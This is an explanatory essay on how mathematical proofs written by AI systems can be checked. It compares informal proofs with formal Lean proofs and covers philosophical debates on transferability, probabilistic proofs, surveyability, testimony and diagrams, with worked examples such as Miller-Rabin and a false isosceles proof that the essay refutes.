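# Checking mathematical proofs written by AI: human reading, formal verification and trust in the producer

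## What kinds of mathematical proof are there, and how is each checked?

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows a statement must be true, given certain definitions and other statements that mathematicians already accept. Other sciences rely on evidence, but mathematicians require proof because examples can't cover every case. Someone could add a million pairs of even numbers and get an even answer each time, but infinitely many pairs would remain untested. A proof covers them all. Once a statement is proved, it is called a theorem and other people build on it. Proofs therefore need to be checked, because a mistake in one can invalidate many later ones. For most of the subject's history, another mathematician did this by reading the argument. Since the late 1960s, mathematicians have also been able to write a proof in an artificial language and have a computer program check it step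 by step. The two methods suit two different kinds of proof, and AI systems now write both kinds.

### One theorem in prose and in code

Bates College's *Lesson Three* (2012), a classroom handout, proves in a few lines that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof goes roughly as follows. An integer is even if it equals 2j for some integer j. Suppose m and n are even. Then m = 2j and n = 2k for some integers j and k, so m + n = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). Since j + k is an integer, m + n is even.

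An informal proof is an argument for expert readers, written in ordinary mathematical prose, symbols and sometimes figures, that leaves out the routine steps. Even a five-line proof about even numbers leaves some out. The teaching text *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even* annotates each line with the rule behind it, and a couple of the annotations concern things that most readers would pass over. The proof writes the two numbers as 2j and 2k because j and k may be different integers; with one letter for both, it would only cover an even number added to itself. It also relies on the fact that the sum of two integers is an integer. The step from 2j + 2k to 2(j + k) uses the distributive law, which hardly anyone names.

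A formal proof is a proof in an exact language in which every step follows a stated rule, so that a program can check it. Avigad, de Moura and colleagues, in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the official tutorial for a language called Lean, prove the same theorem for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). With the letters changed to match the prose above, their short version looks like this:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

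theorem even_add_even {m n : Nat}
    (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) : IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines n to be even if there exists (∃) a natural number k with n = 2 * k. The theorem comes next. In it, `hm` and `hn` name the assumptions that m and n are even, and `IsEven (m + n)` is the conclusion. The last two lines are the proof. The `match` line unpacks the assumptions into a number j with an equation `hj` (m = 2 * j) and a number k with an equation `hk` (n = 2 * k). The final line gives j + k as the number whose double is m + n and justifies this by rewriting (`rw`). It replaces m and n using `hj` and `hk`, then multiplies out 2 * (j + k) with `Nat.mul_add`, the distributive law. Both sides of the equation are then the same expression, which completes the proof.

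The code fills each gap in the prose. The unpacking produces the two letters whether or not the writer thought about them, the rules of the language guarantee that j + k is a natural number, and the distributive law appears by name. But the code omits the equation 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), which is the one line a human reader wants to see. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) describes this as a general difference between informal proofs, which show the successive states of an argument and skip the minor reasons, and formal proofs, which concentrate on the reasons for moving from one state to the next. The tutorial also has a longer version that writes the equations out.

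The prose theorem also covers all integers, including negative ones, while the Lean theorem covers only natural numbers, so the code above does not establish that −4 + 6 is even. ZIB's *tech getting started* (2024), a beginner's guide, gives an integer version. It takes its definition of "even" from a shared library, Mathlib, where a number is even if it equals r + r for some r. According to Mathlib's notes, an older definition used 2 * c instead. For integers the two definitions are equivalent, and a mathematician would use them interchangeably without comment, but the formal proof has to convert between them. The guide also shows a one-line proof that uses a theorem already in the library. This proof is correct, but a reader learns almost nothing about even numbers from it.

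### Readers, proof assistants and kernels

A reader checks an informal proof by asking why each step follows. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman adopts the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's picture of a proof as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who resists until the argument compels belief. Often the skeptic is imaginary, and the writer anticipates the objections. For example, if a proof says that j + k is an integer, the writer might explain that j and k are integers and that the sum of two integers is always an integer.

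How much a proof can leave out depends on who it has to convince. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (Avigad, Commelin and colleagues, 2024) starts with a typical passing remark from a research paper: two vectors are linearly independent because they are eigenvectors of the same map with distinct eigenvalues. In other words, the map only rescales each vector, by different factors, so neither is a multiple of the other. For a specialist, the remark is a complete proof, but a reader who has forgotten why it holds must write out a paragraph of algebra. The Lean version, which declares every object and assumption, takes nearly twenty lines.

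A proof assistant is software in which people, and now AI systems, write and check formal proofs. Hales (2014), in *Developments in Formal Proofs*, stresses that the check starts from the fundamental rules of logic and the axioms of mathematics. The oldest such system, Automath, dates from 1967. Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are still widely used. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, is the most important for the events of 2026.

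People don't write formal proofs down to the axioms by hand. The `rw` in the example is a tactic, a small program that fills in a chain of elementary inferences. Tactics can be elaborate and can have bugs, but they produce a fully detailed proof, which the kernel then checks. The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that decides whether a formal proof is accepted. According to Lean's language reference, it only checks finished proofs, so a faulty tactic may build a bad proof but cannot get the kernel to accept it. As long as the kernel is correct, everything outside it can be complicated, unreliable or written by an AI system. Lean does allow a writer to put `sorry` where a proof is missing. The file still compiles, with a warning, which is one reason that compiling doesn't guarantee a theorem has been proved.

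Most Lean proofs also rest on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, which supplied the definition of "even" in the integer example. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* reports that in 2024 Mathlib held more than 80,000 definitions and 160,000 theorems in about 1.5 million lines, and that teams of reviewers and maintainers moderated its contents. Newsinfo's *Ответы есть, проверить их почти невозможно* reports that it has since passed two million lines. Human review matters because the kernel cannot check whether a definition is the one mathematicians want.

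Formalization is the translation of an informal statement or proof into a formal language. *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018) describes an ordinary proof as a convincing argument that can in principle be turned into a formal one, but concedes that "in principle" was an enormous caveat for a long time, because people had formalized only the simplest proofs. Formalization can also reveal unstated assumptions. When Avigad, Commelin and colleagues tried to extend the eigenvector theorem to a wider class of structures, Lean's error messages led them to the two properties of the original setting that the proof had used without stating them. Once they added these properties as assumptions, Lean accepted the old proof, character for character, for the wider theorem.

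### Validity, meaning and understanding

Any proof raises three separate questions: whether the reasoning is valid, whether it proves the theorem that its author or readers had in mind, and whether anyone understands why the theorem holds. A careful reader of an informal proof tends to answer all three together, which is presumably why mathematicians seldom had to separate them. The kernel that checks a formal proof checks only validity, so the other two questions have to be answered separately.

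A formal proof can be valid without proving the intended theorem. Fermat's last theorem, for example, states that when n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement because it is well formed, but any attempt to prove it would fail. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe how an AI system asked to settle the theorem could make the same mistake and return a certified proof that Fermat was wrong. Every step of that proof would be valid, but it would lack statement fidelity, the match between the formal statement and the theorem as expressed in words. The even-number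 example has a harmless mismatch of this kind, between integers and natural numbers.

Understanding can be missing even when the other two are in order. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, starts from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, then finds he has to add that the solutions should be verified, clearly explained, digested by other mathematicians, and finally absorbed into the standard theory. He adds each requirement because the goal could otherwise be met in a way that nobody wants. For example, a machine-verified proof that no person can explain would meet the goal of a verified solution but not that of a clear explanation. He notes that the online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert has vouched for, and that some submitters say they are not qualified to do so themselves.

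An expert can also grasp the whole strategy of a proof that has a wrong sign in the middle. Klowden and Tao argue that a clear strategy makes such a local error more likely to be repairable, so understanding a proof gives some evidence that the result is true, though the steps still need checking. Whether the theorem was worth proving is a separate question, since Lean will certify trivial statements too. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich gives the example of 17 plus 18 equals 35 in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

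### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. In the 17th century Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime. About a hundred years later Leonhard Euler found that 641 divides it, which anyone can now confirm with one multiplication, 641 × 6,700,417. Similarly, if a proof has 20 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each step, a blind search would have 10²⁰ possible sequences to consider, while a checker who is given the right sequence has only 20 steps to read. Mathematicians and AI systems do not search blindly, but a checker does not have to search at all.

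This advantage depends on the steps being written out, few enough to check, and within the checker's competence. Length alone can reduce it. Klowden and Tao observe that papers in some fields routinely exceed a hundred pages, and that referees do not always check them line by line unless the result is very prominent.

Proofs that split into many cases are harder to check. The four color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ, and the Kepler conjecture concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proofs of both relied on computer calculations too large to check by hand. *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, in The Indian Express, recounts that referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and were unable to certify it as a whole. Hales turned to formalization,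 which took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines.

In a research paper, the phrase "by standard arguments" may cover a gap that would take an afternoon to fill and that only a handful of specialists could fill. A reader who cannot fill it from memory has to find the missing argument, which is a smaller version of the work of finding a proof. The effort needed to check an informal proof therefore depends as much on the reader as on the text.

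A formal proof has no such gaps, and the kernel checks every step in the same way, however long the proof is. The main obstacle used to be translating proofs into formal language, which Klowden and Tao still estimated early in 2026 to take five to ten times the effort of writing the informal proof. That estimate was soon out of date. In September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude formalized a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean, and by October Hales was calling automatic formalization a practical reality. Checking a proof of that length still took considerable computing resources. The Xena post's author, whom Anthropic asked to look at the code, ran out of memory while compiling it and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores.

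### Why the question became urgent

In 2025 AI made headlines by solving contest problems. The start-up Harmonic, for example, won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a system that relies on Lean. Within a year AI systems were writing proofs of open research problems, some in prose, some in code and some in both. In a test that Tao describes, systems available in May 2026 solved seven of ten unpublished research-level problems to the satisfaction of expert referees, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, fewer than half of them with Lean code. In November the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as about 17 million lines of Lean, too much for any human to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians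 obsolete?* (2026) reports that AI-generated work targeted four of the Clay Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize, in a single month. Tao had warned in August of a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", with proofs arriving faster than anyone could verify them. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that the scarce resource is now human attention. People with access to the best systems can now find proofs cheaply, but experts read no faster than before.

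## Can a proof be believed on inspection alone, whoever wrote it?

An expert can see that each line of the proof about even numbers follows from the ones before without knowing who wrote it. The writer could be a fraud or an AI system. Most knowledge requires more trust. Someone who reads about a drug trial, for example, has to believe that the researchers gave the drug and counted the results as they reported. Philosophers call this kind of reliance on another's word testimony. If mathematicians can do without testimony, AI-written proofs only give them more to read, and nobody has to ask whether the system that produced the proofs is reliable. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede state the ideal in terms of a single reader who can, in principle, check a proof without trusting anyone else.

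### What transferability requires

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, gives the fullest account of this ideal as part of a narrower dispute about why mathematicians refuse to publish proofs that rely on random numbers. Easwaran calls a proof transferable if an expert in the field will become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, regardless of how the producer found them. The expert already believes the premises and sees for herself that each step follows, so she can learn from a producer she doesn't trust at all. The term comes from the computer scientist Michael Rabin, who suggested at a meeting in 2005 that probabilistic proofs are "non-transferable" but didn't clearly explain what he meant.

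A transferable proof can skip steps, as long as the experts it addresses can fill the gaps and be convinced. Specialists differ in which gaps they can fill, so the same proof may be transferable in one community and not in another. The skipped steps must also be valid, because experts can agree on bad reasoning. Easwaran mentions the early nineteenth century, when experts in analysis arguably did so. A transferable proof can also cite other papers if a reader could check them in the same way. It doesn't have to explain why the theorem is true, so a tedious check of 500 cases is transferable if the reader can go through them.

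A mathematician working alone would not need transferability, since she knows how she got her results. Easwaran sees it as a benefit to the community because it keeps the evidence public, so when standards of rigor rise, later readers can find mistakes that earlier ones missed. Dutilh Novaes (2012), in *Deductive proofs*, connects transferability to her view of proof as a dialogue with a skeptic, since a writer who expects no trust has to put everything the skeptic needs on the page. All this mainly describes what mathematicians accept, and Easwaran leaves open whether they are right to insist on transferability.

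### A test for primes that relies on random numbers

The Miller-Rabin test quickly checks whether a large number is prime. Trial division, which tries every possible divisor up to the square root, can take nearly 10²⁰ divisions for a 40-digit number. The Miller-Rabin test takes a few thousand multiplications, but it leaves a small chance of error.

To test an odd number n, halve n − 1 until the result is odd, and call the result d. Choose a base a between 2 and n − 2. Raise a to the power d and keep only the remainder after division by n. Keep squaring the remainder and reducing it again until the exponent of a reaches (n − 1)/2. The number n passes for this base if the first remainder is 1 or if any remainder is n − 1.

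Every prime passes for every base. When n is prime, squaring once more, which brings the exponent to n − 1, always gives a remainder of 1. The only remainders whose squares give 1 are then 1 and n − 1, so the sequence can only reach 1 by starting there or by going through n − 1. A number that fails for even one base is therefore certainly composite, meaning that it has smaller factors.

Composite numbers sometimes pass too, but Rabin proved in 1980 that each passes for at most a quarter of the bases. If a tester draws k bases at random, a composite number passes all of them with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. With ten bases, this is below one in a million.

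The number n = 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 is small enough to work through. Here n − 1 = 560 = 2⁴ × 35, so d is 35 and the exponents are 35, 70, 140 and 280.

| Base a | a³⁵ | a⁷⁰ | a¹⁴⁰ | a²⁸⁰ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 560 | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| 101 | 560 | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| 103 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| 2 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | fails |

In the row for base 2, squaring 67 gives 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so the square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only positive numbers below it whose squares leave that remainder.

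Suppose a producer announces that 561 is prime and publishes the calculations for bases 50, 101 and 103. A reader can confirm every number in the calculations. If the bases had been chosen at random, this would be fairly good evidence, because a composite number passes with three random bases at most once in 64 tries. For 561, only 8 of the 558 available bases pass, so three random ones would all pass about three times in a million. But this producer searched for bases that pass, which is why every calculation is correct even though 561 is composite.

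A reader can't tell from the page, however carefully she checks it, whether 50, 101 and 103 were chosen at random, because a random draw is as likely to produce them as any other three numbers. She has to take the producer's word for how they were chosen, so Easwaran counts the published test as non-transferable. He also considers a fixed public list of bases, perhaps from the digits of π. The producer could then no longer choose the bases, but in some problems could still choose the number. If a theorem needs only one prime from a large set, a dishonest producer can search the set for a composite number that happens to pass.

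The figure 4⁻ᵏ is also easy to misread as a limit on the chance that a number that passed the test is composite. It limits the chance that a composite number passes. To find the chance that a number that passed is composite, a reader also needs to know how likely it was to be prime before the test. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that it is composite after passing are at most the odds before the test multiplied by 4⁻ᵏ. If the odds against a number being prime start at 999 to 1, passing with 20 random bases reduces the chance that it is composite to less than one in a billion.

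### The case for accepting random tests

Don Fallis, the philosopher whom Easwaran was answering, thinks that mathematicians may have no good reason to refuse such evidence. His *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002) goes through the goals that might explain the refusal. The obvious one is avoiding error, but a random test can have a lower overall error rate than trial division, which mathematicians accept. A long trial division gives a person or machine more chances to slip than a short random test does, and the tester can make the chance of unlucky bases as small as she likes by drawing more bases.

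The number of steps may not be the best reason for this. If n is the product of two primes, only one of the divisions up to the square root shows that n is composite, and a slip in that division makes n look prime. In the random test, most bases show that a composite number is composite, so a wrong verdict requires bad luck or a slip at every base. Fallis's conclusion holds either way, at least for accidental slips, though a faulty program could spoil both methods.

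Fallis points out that although later readers can recheck the steps of an ordinary proof, they may take years to find a mistake or never find it. Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four color theorem stood for eleven years. In another case, two groups of topologists had proofs of contradictory results, and nobody could find the mistake in either. Someone who doubts the result of a random primality test can repeat it with more bases. The wish to understand why a theorem holds also doesn't explain why mathematicians refuse to accept such tests as proof, since they accept trial division, which provides little understanding. In a mailing-list message, *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics* ought to publish results confirmed by such tests.

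Easwaran concedes nearly all of this. A long published proof may well be more likely to contain an error than a random test. But an expert can check the proof herself, and she can't check that the bases in somebody else's test were chosen at random. It is less clear whether this advantage justifies excluding random tests, since readers of an experiment also have to trust the report, and scientists learn a great deal by accepting this.

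In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami instead looks for the difference by comparing probabilistic proofs with lotteries. Someone who holds one ticket in a million can be almost sure that it will lose, yet many people would hesitate to say that she knows it. Easwaran had already resisted this comparison, because the ticket holder would be just as confident if she held the winning ticket, whereas a composite number would very probably have failed the primality test.

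### When the reader draws the numbers

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, objects that a sensible author wouldn't ask readers to trust a list of bases. She would write that 2⁶⁹⁷²⁵⁹³ − 1 is prime and that readers can confirm this by running the Miller-Rabin test for as many rounds as they like. The bases she used herself are part of the history of how she got the result, like a remark that she first proved a lemma in a different way. Easwaran had anticipated a similar objection and replied that a reader who draws new bases follows different steps, and so ends up with a different proof. Jackson answers that readers of ordinary proofs also follow different steps. If a paper states without comment that 3/10 < 4/13, one reader will cross-multiply and get 39 < 40, and another will compare decimals.

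Jackson's argument about trust in the producer is stronger than Easwaran's. A reader who is told that 561 is prime and tests it with a base she draws at random will catch the error more than 98% of the time on the first try, whoever made the claim. But Easwaran is right that the published rows for 50, 101 and 103 prove nothing. They mostly disagree about whether instructions for producing evidence count as a proof.

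Computer scientists have developed a theory of interactive proofs, in which the reader, called the verifier, asks a prover random questions that the prover can't predict. Suppose the prover claims that two networks are different, rather than one network with two sets of labels. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks are different, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

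An interactive proof convinces the verifier even though she doesn't trust the prover. A transcript of the exchange would convince nobody else, because the two could have agreed on the questions beforehand. Scott Aaronson reports in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* that interactive proofs have found uses in cryptography but not in mathematical research.

### Surveyability and the four color theorem

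A proof can also be too big to inspect. In their 1976 proof of the four color theorem, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some map needs five colors and considered the smallest such map. They listed more than a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. A computer then confirmed that none of the arrangements can occur in it, so no map needs five colors. According to UNH Magazine, the calculations took 1,200 hours.

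Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, report that the audience at an early talk on the proof split by age. People over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-color theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his view, traditional proofs are convincing, formalizable and surveyable. A proof is surveyable, roughly, if a person can look it over and verify it. Appel and Haken's proof was convincing and formalizable, but nobody could survey it. Tymoczko compared the computer to a laboratory instrument, because confidence in it depends on facts about how the machine works. He concluded that mathematicians now knew a theorem partly by experiment, with the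 risk of error that experiments carry.

Part of the difficulty is that Tymoczko used "survey" in different senses. Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler between local surveyability, the ability to check every step, and global surveyability, the ability to see that the steps together would prove the theorem. The four color proof lacks local surveyability, but an expert can see that the theorem follows if the list is complete and every arrangement on it passes the computer's test. With the published random test for 561, by contrast, a reader can check every line and still can't tell whether the lines support the conclusion.

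Several philosophers denied that anything fundamental had changed. Paul Teller argued that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's argument doesn't become a different kind of argument because someone else finds it too complicated to follow. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker said that calculation has an empirical side whether a person or a machine does it, so the computer introduced nothing new. Appel's practical answer, which resembles Jackson's point about random tests, was that any reader who worried about the calculations could program them and run them on another computer.

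Dag Prawitz took a position in between, agreeing that such a theorem is known partly through experience but holding that a computer's report of a proof could be more trustworthy than a person's. This seems right, and it separates two questions that Tymoczko treated as one, whether a belief depends on experience and how likely it is to be wrong.

### Does relying on someone else make the knowledge empirical?

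Philosophers call knowledge a priori if the reasons for it don't depend on observation. Mathematics is traditionally considered a priori, and Tyler Burge argued that a theorem can be known this way even when someone accepts it because a computer or a colleague reported it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he defended an Acceptance Principle, by which people are entitled to rely on what others tell them unless they have reason for doubt. His argument, which doesn't depend on observing how often people are right, is that intelligible words indicate thought, thought indicates a rational source, and a rational source can normally be relied on to present the truth.

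In 1993 Burge concluded that a belief based on testimony can be purely a priori. A listener has to hear the words, but hearing them only gives her access to the claim, much as paper gives a mathematician access to her own earlier steps. He later extended the idea to Appel and Haken's computer, on the grounds that it carried out the same kinds of reasoning as a person. Kai-Yee Wong argues similarly, against Tymoczko and against Detlefsen and Luker, that experience can enable someone to know a theorem without being part of the justification.

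Burge withdrew the strong conclusion in 2013. He had inferred that the support testimony gives a belief doesn't depend on perception, because in some cases it remains even when the listener misperceives the words. He came to think that testimony supports the belief in these cases only because people presume that perception is generally reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has since held that all knowledge from testimony is at least minimally empirical, though he still thinks people can rely on another's word without first inferring that the speaker is trustworthy.

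This debate is of limited help to a reader deciding whether to believe an AI-written proof. The Acceptance Principle is only a starting point, and evidence of unreliability overrides it. An AI system can write a fluent proof that is wrong, so the intelligibility of its proof is only weak evidence that the proof is correct. The reader then has to examine the proof itself or the system's record.

### Proofs too large for one reader

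Mathematicians rely on testimony all the time. Easwaran gives the example of an analyst who learns that a side question she was working on is equivalent to an axiom that set theorists have shown to be independent of the standard ones. She stops trying to prove it, and doesn't work through the set theory. A topologist may likewise reduce a problem to an algebraic one and then look up the answer. A mathematician will want to check everything in the core of her own research, but she can't check every result she cites.

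The classification of finite simple groups is the extreme case. Finite groups describe symmetries, and the simple ones are the building blocks of all the others. The theorem sorts these simple groups into known families plus 26 exceptions. Dozens of mathematicians wrote the proof, which runs to around 10,000 pages across hundreds of papers and books. Referees have gone through all of it, but Easwaran notes that no one person has been able to follow the whole proof.

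He replies that transferability concerns what an expert could check in principle. A group theorist can open any of the papers and verify any step she likes, so she doesn't have to take any particular step on trust. That is true of each step, but it doesn't follow that she could verify all of them. She can choose which pages to check, but she will still depend on colleagues for the rest, so her belief in the theorem rests partly on their testimony.

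Computer proofs can be far too long for a person to inspect in practice, even if inspection is possible in principle. Yu and Jia (2025) note in *Truth Without Comprehension* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture expands into hundreds of millions of elementary inferences. At their assumed pace of 1,000 inferences an hour, a full-time reader would need about 50 years for every hundred million.

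Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell suggest that a proof should convince the community rather than the individual. Each part of the classification of finite simple groups has had some competent reader, and group theorists know that their colleagues have done this reading. On this view the proof transfers to group theorists collectively, even though it is too long for any one of them to check. They still have to take one another's word, but they don't have to take the producer's, and that is what matters when the producer is untrusted. This works as long as there are enough competent readers to cover the whole proof.

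Mistakes are harder to fit into this account. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional spaces, contained some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. Other mathematicians were able to repair these with the methods Perelman had introduced, and they credit him with the proof. Yet a proof with a serious mistake isn't transferable as it stands, because to be convinced, a reader has to notice the mistake and work out a repair without help from the text.

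Some philosophers have therefore proposed a weaker requirement, that a proof be correct in outline and that experts be able to fix its faults with existing methods. This fits what mathematicians accept in practice. It also gives up part of the original ideal, because a reader who suspects an error she can't find is relying on other people to be able to fix it. The objection to the published random test still applies under this requirement, because the rows for 50, 101 and 103 contain no mistake to fix. They lack information about how the producer chose them.

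### Running a formal proof on one's own machine

Length matters much less in a formal proof. A reader can download a file from a producer she has never heard of, run Lean's kernel on her own computer and learn whether every step follows. Like someone who draws her own bases, she controls the check.

Whether a formally verified proof is transferable depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The reader has considered only a message that the kernel accepted the steps, not the steps themselves. Easwaran, writing about computer proofs in general, regards them as transferable in principle but borderline, and he counts mathematicians' own uncertainty about accepting them as support for his account. A deterministic program takes the reader through the same steps as the producer, and she can inspect any part of the reasoning she doubts. Under Jackson's more permissive definition, which lets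 readers do work of their own, a formal proof is almost certainly transferable.

The reader does have to trust the checker, the compiler that turned its code into machine instructions, the operating system and the processor. Yu and Jia give examples of faults at several of these levels and worry about a regress, in which every verifier needs a verifier of its own. A fault in the checker could let a false theorem through, but the checker still helps a reader who distrusts the producer. Its verdict doesn't depend on the producer's honesty, it existed before the proof did, and other people have used it on other work.

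In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2025) apply Burge's idea about computers to AI systems. They think the output of Appel and Haken's program could give a priori knowledge because the program repeated forms of reasoning that people use and understand. They consider a large language model too opaque for that. But they argue that if its output goes through a checker that automates human ways of checking proofs, mathematicians can gain a priori knowledge from it, even when nobody could survey the proof.

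In practice, not everyone can run the check. Yu and Jia describe the 2016 solution of the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about splitting the whole numbers into two groups. The solution's certificate is about 200 terabytes and takes roughly two days to check on a computing cluster. A reader without that hardware has to believe whoever ran the check, and if that was the producer, she is still relying on the producer.

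## When can a diagram serve as a proof?

Many informal proofs include figures, and in geometry and topology a step sometimes depends on one. A figure is easier to doubt than a line of algebra because it shows one triangle or knot that the producer chose, while the theorem usually covers infinitely many. Many mathematicians have therefore held that a figure can suggest a proof or help a reader follow it, but can't be part of it.

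The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics* (2015) traces this attitude to the late 19th century. Moritz Pasch wrote in 1882 that a real proof is completely independent of the figure. Bertrand Russell said that the best books contain no figures, and Edmund Landau published a calculus textbook without any. In 1986 the philosopher Neil Tennant argued that a diagram has no place in a proof, because a proof consists only of sentences. A figure can be unfaithful, showing something the description rules out, or over-specific, showing an accidental feature the description leaves open.

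### A proof that every triangle is isosceles

A famous false proof that every triangle ABC has two equal sides, AB and AC, uses an inaccurate figure. Seoane (2022) credits the proof to Rouse Ball, who printed it in 1905.

Draw the line that bisects the angle at A, and the line that cuts BC in half at right angles. If they are the same line, the triangle is isosceles already. Otherwise they meet at a point P, which the figure places inside the triangle. From P, drop perpendiculars to the sides, meeting AB at E and AC at F. The argument then goes as follows:

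1. Triangles AEP and AFP share the side AP and have equal angles at A and right angles at E and F. They are therefore congruent, so AE = AF and PE = PF.
2. P lies on the perpendicular bisector of BC, so PB = PC.
3. Triangles PEB and PFC have right angles at E and F, equal longest sides PB and PC, and equal sides PE and PF. They are congruent too, so EB = FC.
4. Therefore AB = AE + EB = AF + FC = AC.

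The equalities in the first three steps are all true, but the position of P is wrong. Bogomolny's *All Triangles Are Isosceles* explains that both lines pass through the same point on the circle around the triangle, halfway along the arc that BC cuts off on the side away from A. P is therefore always outside the triangle. If AB is the longer side, E falls between A and B, but F falls beyond C, on the extension of AC. The last step should therefore subtract on that side, giving AC = AF − FC. In a triangle with AB = 6 and AC = 4, for example, AE and AF are both 5, and EB and FC are both 1, so AB is 5 + 1 and AC is 5 − 1.

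The text doesn't justify the claim that F lies between A and C. A reader takes it from the figure without noticing. Moving P outside the triangle isn't enough to repair the figure because, as MathPages points out, the argument still leads to AB = AC if E and F both fall outside too.

The encyclopedia entry describes such errors as rare and usually avoidable with a little care. That is reasonable when the person drawing is honest. But Bogomolny calls the original figure intentionally misleading, and a dishonest producer can also choose a triangle that makes the error hard to see. With sides of 6 and 5.9, F lies only 0.05 beyond C, and the thickness of a pencil line could hide the mistake.

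### A square of dots

An accurate figure may still show only one case. The sum of the first n odd numbers, 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1), is always n². The traditional picture is a square of dots split into L-shaped layers. In the version below, for n = 4, each numeral represents a dot and is the number of its layer.

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

A four-by-four square of dots can be divided into layers of 1, 3, 5 and 7 dots, starting from one corner. Counting the dots shows only that the first four odd numbers add up to 4², and counting bigger squares would only add more cases. A pattern that holds for several cases can fail at the next. If one to five points on a circle are joined by straight lines, the lines cut the disk into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32.

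Enlarging a square with k dots on each side to one with k + 1 takes k new dots along one edge, k along the adjacent edge and one in the corner. That makes 2k + 1 new dots, the next odd number after 2k − 1. This step works for any k, so starting with one dot and repeating the step shows that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n. This is a proof by mathematical induction, and the picture is an example of its main step.

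Philosophers disagree about whether someone who sees the result in the picture, without explicitly checking that the method works for every n, has followed a proof. On a strict view, she must make that check. On a more relaxed view, it is enough that she was alert enough to have noticed if the method didn't generalize. The encyclopedia entry applies these views to a similar picture for 1 + 2 + … + n, in which two triangles of dots make a rectangle. The formula holds for n = 1, but the visual method doesn't work there because one dot doesn't form a triangle. Commentators often miss this, which, according to the entry, suggests that they often lack the alertness the relaxed view requires.

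Larvor (2019), in *From Euclidean Geometry to knots and nets*, takes a less strict view, that anyone who understands the rectangle can see that it doesn't depend on n. The strict view seems better for a reader checking someone else's proof, because she can't inspect how alert the producer was, but she can write down the step from k to k + 1 and check it herself.

### What Euclid takes from a figure

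Euclid's *Elements* relies on figures throughout, and later mathematicians regarded this as a gap in its proofs. Yet its results have held up well. In *The Euclidean Diagram* (written in the 1990s, published in 2008), the philosopher Kenneth Manders explains why by examining which facts Euclid takes from a figure.

Manders distinguishes exact from co-exact features of a diagram. An exact feature, such as two lengths being equal, can disappear with the slightest change to the drawing. A co-exact feature, such as one region lying inside another or two lines crossing, survives some range of changes. Euclid takes only co-exact facts from the figure and takes equalities from the text, where he has assumed or proved them.

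The first proposition of the *Elements*, I.1, shows how to construct an equilateral triangle on a given line segment AB. The triangle's third vertex is a point C where the circle centered on A that passes through B crosses the circle centered on B that passes through A. AC equals AB because both are radii of the first circle, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the second, so all three sides are equal. The proof relies on the figure only for the existence of C. The equalities follow from the definition of a circle, so measuring the sides in the figure would add nothing to the argument.

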